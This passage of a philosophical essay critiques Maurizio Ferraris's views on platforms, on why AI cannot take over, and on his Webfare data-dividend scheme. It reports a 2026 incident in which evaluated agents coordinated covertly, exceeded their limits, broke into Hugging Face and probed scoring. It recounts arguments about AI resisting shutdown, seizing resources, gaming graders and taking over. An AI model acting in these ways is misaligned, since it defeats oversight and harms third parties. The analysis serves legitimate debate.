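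They also doubt that companies can separate ideas from behaviour. Lifestyles and consumption patterns carry ideas, and firms already analyse political opinion with the tools they use for customer feedback. Individuals also matter to the platforms. Medicine is becoming personal, and a company with someone's biometric data may know what will happen to their health before they do. City cameras can single out someone whose name is unknown.

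Persichetti and Santalucia cite the replacement of products by services as an example of steering. A customer who once bought a product outright now pays repeatedly for a service that adapts to them and makes them dependent on it. They add that many services use points, prizes and rankings, methods that come from experiments on conditioning. Ferraris views such games more favorably because he thinks people show what they are like more clearly when they play than when they work. But when a game is designed to keep people playing, their behavior may mainly reflect how well the design works.

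The reviewers' central complaint is that Ferraris recognises but underestimates the power imbalance between the few private companies that set the rules and everyone else. His plan to tax the platforms would not settle who owns the data. They find his talk of "communism realised" seductive and dangerously reassuring, since inequality is still growing.

Some of these points are assertions, and the review contains no measurements of how much profiling changes people. But the criticism of Ferraris's distinction between money and ideas is sound. Zuboff's argument strengthens it, because a company that sells predictions has a commercial reason to make them come true. Ferraris responds to talk of mass manipulation by saying that no mind was ever free of the influence of culture, religion and politics. That is true, but some influences are stronger or harder to notice than others, and their strength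 is an empirical question.

### Experiments on feeds

In a field experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either a chronological feed or one ranked by the platform's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

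Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This is hysteresis in Ferraris's sense, since the effect outlasted its cause through a record, namely the list of accounts each person followed. The finding supports his general principle but counts against the claim that technology merely reveals what was already there.

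In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, then showed some users more of these posts and others fewer. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder among users who saw more of the posts and warmer among those who saw fewer.

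These effects are modest and do not amount to control over users, but they support Persichetti and Santalucia's claim that platforms steer people, at least on political matters and on this platform. They also make it harder to use the Web as evidence about human beings, because records of what people read and whom they follow partly reflect what the platform showed them. The people with the million phones at the concert, for example, may have gone because an app recommended it.

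## Why Ferraris is optimistic about artificial intelligence

Ferraris is optimistic about artificial intelligence mainly because he thinks machines cannot want anything and so will never take over. He also hopes the wealth they help create can support the people whose jobs they replace, although this depends on political choices rather than on the nature of machines. He remains optimistic while accepting that companies profit from people's data and that no mind is free of outside influence.

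### Internal and external purpose

In *Intelligence as a human life form*, Ferraris (2024) bases his case on a distinction between internal and external purpose. A tool has an external purpose, which is the use someone made it for. An organism, such as a beaver, has only an internal purpose, which is to stay alive. Ferraris warns against treating parts of the body as tools. In his view, the mind is no more designed for knowledge than the nose is for holding up spectacles.

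Organisms have to eat, so they have to look ahead. Ferraris told Fossati Levi that the most down-to-earth form of this concern is wondering where to have dinner. Because humans meet their needs with tools and institutions, they also acquire purposes that their bodies alone would not give them. Rousseau's natural man could not have wanted to become an associate professor, because there were no universities. People can fail at such purposes or stop seeing the point of them, so Ferraris can imagine a human, but not a lion, asking what sense it all makes.

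Death gives organisms an urgency that computers lack. A light bulb can go on and off many times, but a dead organism can't be switched back on. Ferraris says that when a computer's battery runs flat, the computer switches off without caring, feeling ill or fighting another computer for its battery.

### The argument against a takeover

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. A machine could take over only if it had purposes of its own.
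2. Such purposes arise from need, in bodies that must eat and that die for good.
3. Machines have no such bodies and no needs.
4. Therefore, machines will not take over.

Ferraris allows in this argument that AI could become "infinitely more skilled" than people, so no test score could refute it. He thinks the word "intelligence" applies to machines only in the way "leg" applies to tables, and that fearing an AI takeover is like worrying that a table leg will start walking. The gun example is similar, since people who fear a gun may overlook the person holding it.

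Ferraris also argues that fears like those about AI are old. Plato, who ran a school, worried about writing when elementary schools had begun to teach it, and Ferraris hears the same complaints about ChatGPT. This shows that people often fear new techniques, but some of those fears turn out to be right, as when doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s.

An anonymous reviewer of the article raised a harder objection, which Ferraris printed and answered. The reviewer argued that humans also follow rules, which come from their genes and their society, and that future AI systems might come to value their own existence and so gain a kind of internal purpose. Ferraris grants the point about humans but says his distinction would hold even if nobody had free will. For him, it rests on the fact that people exist for no purpose beyond living, and that their bodily "first nature" always overrides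 society's demands. He argues that a machine "remains inert" without human intervention, and that any internal purpose it seems to have is a simulation that started with people.

### What changes in *La pelle*

In 2024 Ferraris mostly tried to make AI look ordinary, comparing it to an automatic lawnmower. In *La pelle. Che cosa significa pensare nell'epoca dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), he put more weight on what humans have and machines lack. *La pelle* means "the skin", which Fedriga (2025), in *Salvare la pelle*, describes as the place where the world touches the organism. Engineers could cover a robot in artificial skin, but it would still lack the need that drives a living thing to survive and choose. Fedriga also takes from the book the idea that a machine can continue a line of thought but never begin one, because beginning takes a will.

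That idea is harder to defend than the claim about need. A program that works for hours on a short instruction takes many steps that nobody suggested. A person still has to give the instruction, but that is beginning in a much weaker sense.

*La pelle* also connects the fear of machines with the question of who profits from them. Ferraris writes that computers need our input as a vampire needs blood, and that this blood must return to us. The image fits rather badly because machines have no needs, but he means that AI depends on records of human life. He developed the political side in another book, *Comunismo digitale* (2025), and in the press. Webfare, the website of his research project, lists an August 2025 column in *Corriere della Sera* in which he urged Europe to build a "digital welfare" on the Web's data. In a lecture that September, he described AI as a repository of human knowledge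 rather than an autonomous subject. His reasons for ruling out a takeover hardly changed, but he now focused less on calming people and more on who should get the money.

### Whether purposes need a body

The claim that machines have no needs is the safest part of the argument. A computer requires electricity, but there is no good evidence that losing it is bad *for the computer* in the way that starving is bad for a cat. Some philosophers think a machine might one day have feelings, and Ferraris would have to answer them if he wanted to rule this out forever.

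It is less clear that purposes always depend on need. Hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause, which in Ferraris's terms is an external purpose that society has given them. He could answer that bodily need still prevails in the end, because strikers who persist will die. But until then they act for the cause and against the need from which he derives all purposes. So even if every human purpose began with hunger, an acquired purpose can lead people to act in ways that do not serve the body and sometimes destroy it.

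Ferraris can reply that the striker had to be alive to care about the cause. This is a reasonable account of caring, but a takeover would require only that a system steer events effectively towards some result, whether or not the result mattered to it.

### Harm without wanting

The premise that a takeover requires purposes of one's own is therefore the weakest, because humans can lose control of something that does not want control. Ferraris's own remarks about Covid-19 count against the premise. He took the pandemic as proof that humans do not master nature, though a virus has no metabolism of its own and wants nothing.

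A machine with an external purpose could also have a use for power. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot would have a reason to prevent this, even if it did not fear death. The same robot might take a charged battery from another machine, although it would not feel ill without one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. Ferraris cites Bostrom's book in his 2024 article but does not answer this argument.

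An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, pursue the purposes people give them. Agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

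None of these agents was hungry or afraid of dying. People had built them, trained them and started the test, so Ferraris is right that human intervention came first. But "inert" poorly describes what the agents did next. In 2024 he could point out that people put questions to ChatGPT and not the other way round, whereas hundreds of agents working together need far less prompting. The case was a single break-in during a test of hacking skills, which is still a long way from a takeover. It shows only that software can do serious unauthorised things in pursuit of a purpose unrelated to survival.

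Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback, thinks much worse could follow. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If graders give high marks to a report that hides its mistakes, training makes hidden mistakes more likely, although nobody wanted them. A very capable system trained this way might find that controlling whatever produces the score is the surest way to get a high one.

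Christiano's three-year forecast is one expert's view, and other experts expect much slower progress. But Christiano never mentions a thirst for power in his reasoning, so Ferraris cannot answer him by showing that machines have none. Ferraris would have to show that training cannot produce systems that competently pursue the wrong result, and his argument about metabolism gives no reason to believe that.

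### Blame and danger

Ferraris could reply that humans are responsible. This answer to Christiano or to the Hugging Face case is a reconstruction, but it is based on what Ferraris has written. He writes that trying to make ChatGPT moral is no more sensible than trying to moralise the daggers that killed Caesar. In his view, only human organisms can be moral agents, and programming ethical rules into a machine does not make it one. On this reasoning, the people who designed, trained and ran OpenAI's agents are answerable for the break-in, and saying that the agents did it would evade that responsibility.

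This is a good answer to the question of blame. It stops companies from blaming their products, and it fits Ferraris's complaint that talk of domination by machines provides excuses. But it leaves open which humans are responsible. Ferraris raises this question himself about self-driving cars, where either the user or the programmer might be responsible, but he treats the growing number of such questions as a distraction. He needs to answer them, because saying that humans are responsible changes very little if nobody in particular is responsible.

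A technology can be dangerous even when someone is fully responsible for it, as when an engineer's bridge collapses. Someone who starts a thousand agents may not know what they will do, unlike someone who aims a gun. Even lawnmowers are a less reassuring example than Ferraris suggests. Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) tested robotic mowers on dead hedgehogs and found that the machines had to touch the animals to detect them, and that some models cut them badly. The makers needed to change these mowers even though the machines had no intentions of their own.

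Ferraris's own account is compatible with this. He notes that a table knife has a rounded tip, which builds an ethical principle into the tool without making the knife moral. Much of the work on AI safety is an attempt to find the equivalent of the rounded tip. Yet he calls the primacy of ethics over technology "not only useless but harmful", because he thinks the effort could be used more productively. That may be a fair complaint about committees that produce only statements of principle, but it doesn't apply to work on keeping agents inside their test environment. His insistence that humans are responsible for machines gives him more reason to support that work.

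### Jobs, habitat and consumption

Ferraris does not think people can be complacent. He told Fossati Levi that humans are sawing off the branch they are sitting on. The planet will be fine, he said, but people are ruining the part of it that suits them. Russo (2025), in *Pensare con la pelle. Tecnica, volontà e destino umano nell'era dell'AI*, likewise sees the real challenge as the ecological and human effects of accumulating technology, not domination by machines. Cars and power stations have warmed the climate without having a will, so Ferraris already accepts that people can do themselves enormous harm with such machines, and he could say the same about AI.

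He also expects AI to take jobs. In *Dal Welfare al Webfare*, a column for *La Stampa*, Ferraris (2021) proposed a modest tax on the large platforms to retrain people who lose their work and keep them involved in social life. His optimism about these people rests on consumption. He regards it as the one economic function that machines cannot take over, since a machine can bake and deliver bread but cannot be hungry.

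Ferraris argues in *Webfare* that recording what people consume turns it into capital and so produces an "artificial intelligence". Platforms gain far more from this capital than users do. In his 2023 manifesto, *WEBFARE*, he proposes distributing the proceeds by need instead of merit, because people can argue endlessly about who deserves what but not about whether someone is thirsty.

People's needs give machines a purpose, but they don't provide the money to buy what machines produce. A hungry person who cannot pay doesn't help keep a bakery open, and the owners of automated firms could produce mainly for one another. Consumption cannot be automated, but that doesn't guarantee anyone an income, so Ferraris needs a separate mechanism to provide one.

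Wages are becoming a less promising way for people to share in the gains, at least in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that this put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure does not show that AI caused the decline or that anything else is replacing wages, but it does support Ferraris's view that people cannot rely on wages alone.

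### Webfare and the bank

Ferraris's proposed mechanism, Webfare, relies on people's right under European law to ask platforms for a copy of their data. Intermediary bodies called "Virtue Banks" would pool these copies, earn money from them, and spend it on pensions, healthcare and education. Ferraris told Fossati Levi in 2023 that he was planning an experiment with a bank. The bank would combine and interpret its account holders' data, and the proceeds would go to people who lose their jobs to automation or need more training, rather than to the account holders. He thought philosophers could now attempt such projects because writing an algorithm costs far less than building a factory, whereas Marx had needed Engels, whose family owned factories.

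An invented example shows why he prefers to distribute the money by need. Suppose 100,000 customers pool their data, which earns €50 a year per customer, or €5 million in all. An equal share would make little difference to anyone. Dividing the money among 500 customers who had lost their jobs would give each of them €10,000. But if 5,000 customers lost their jobs to automation, each would get only €1,000, so the payments would shrink as more people needed them.

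The plan has changed since 2023. An agreement recorded by the University of Turin provided for a feasibility study of a mutual data platform and a business plan. The platform would return value first to the members of a cooperative bank, then to its customers and local communities. Ferraris and Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Torino who leads the project with him, name the partner in *WEBFARE (FISA 2022)* as Cassa Centrale Banca, an Italian cooperative bank.

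In November 2025 the university announced €1.53 million of government funding for the project. Politecnico di Torino's *Trasformare i dati del web in un nuovo bene comune* (2025) does not mention the bank, but describes a possible trial modelled on a Swiss pension fund. Members could give the fund a "digital twin" of their data to lend or sell, and the income would spare them higher contributions. This would be useful, but it would benefit people who already have a pension fund, which is different from helping those who have lost their work.

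Ferraris also describes the source of the value in different ways. In the announcement he calls data "a form of work", but five days earlier, according to Webfare, he had told *La Stampa* that the value comes mainly from consumption, not work. The difference matters because workers can claim pay in proportion to what they produce, whereas he wants to share the money by need.

The project's organisers were still building the platform in 2026, according to Webfare's *Your social value*, and they list Italy's social security institute and finance ministry among their partners. Recent publications on Webfare range from machine unlearning to surface water forecasting, but none gives results from a trial with bank customers, so there is no public evidence yet of how much money such a scheme would raise.

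Its earnings may be limited because people can pass on data without giving them up, which Ferraris counts as an advantage. The University of Turin's *Web Fairness and Resilience (WEBFARE)* describes data as renewable for this reason, and it is why he can propose a communism without expropriation. But the platforms also keep their own copies, so they retain the power that the *Anuac* reviewers thought he underestimated. A company that wants to know what Italians buy could go to a cooperative bank or keep paying a platform that has far more data.
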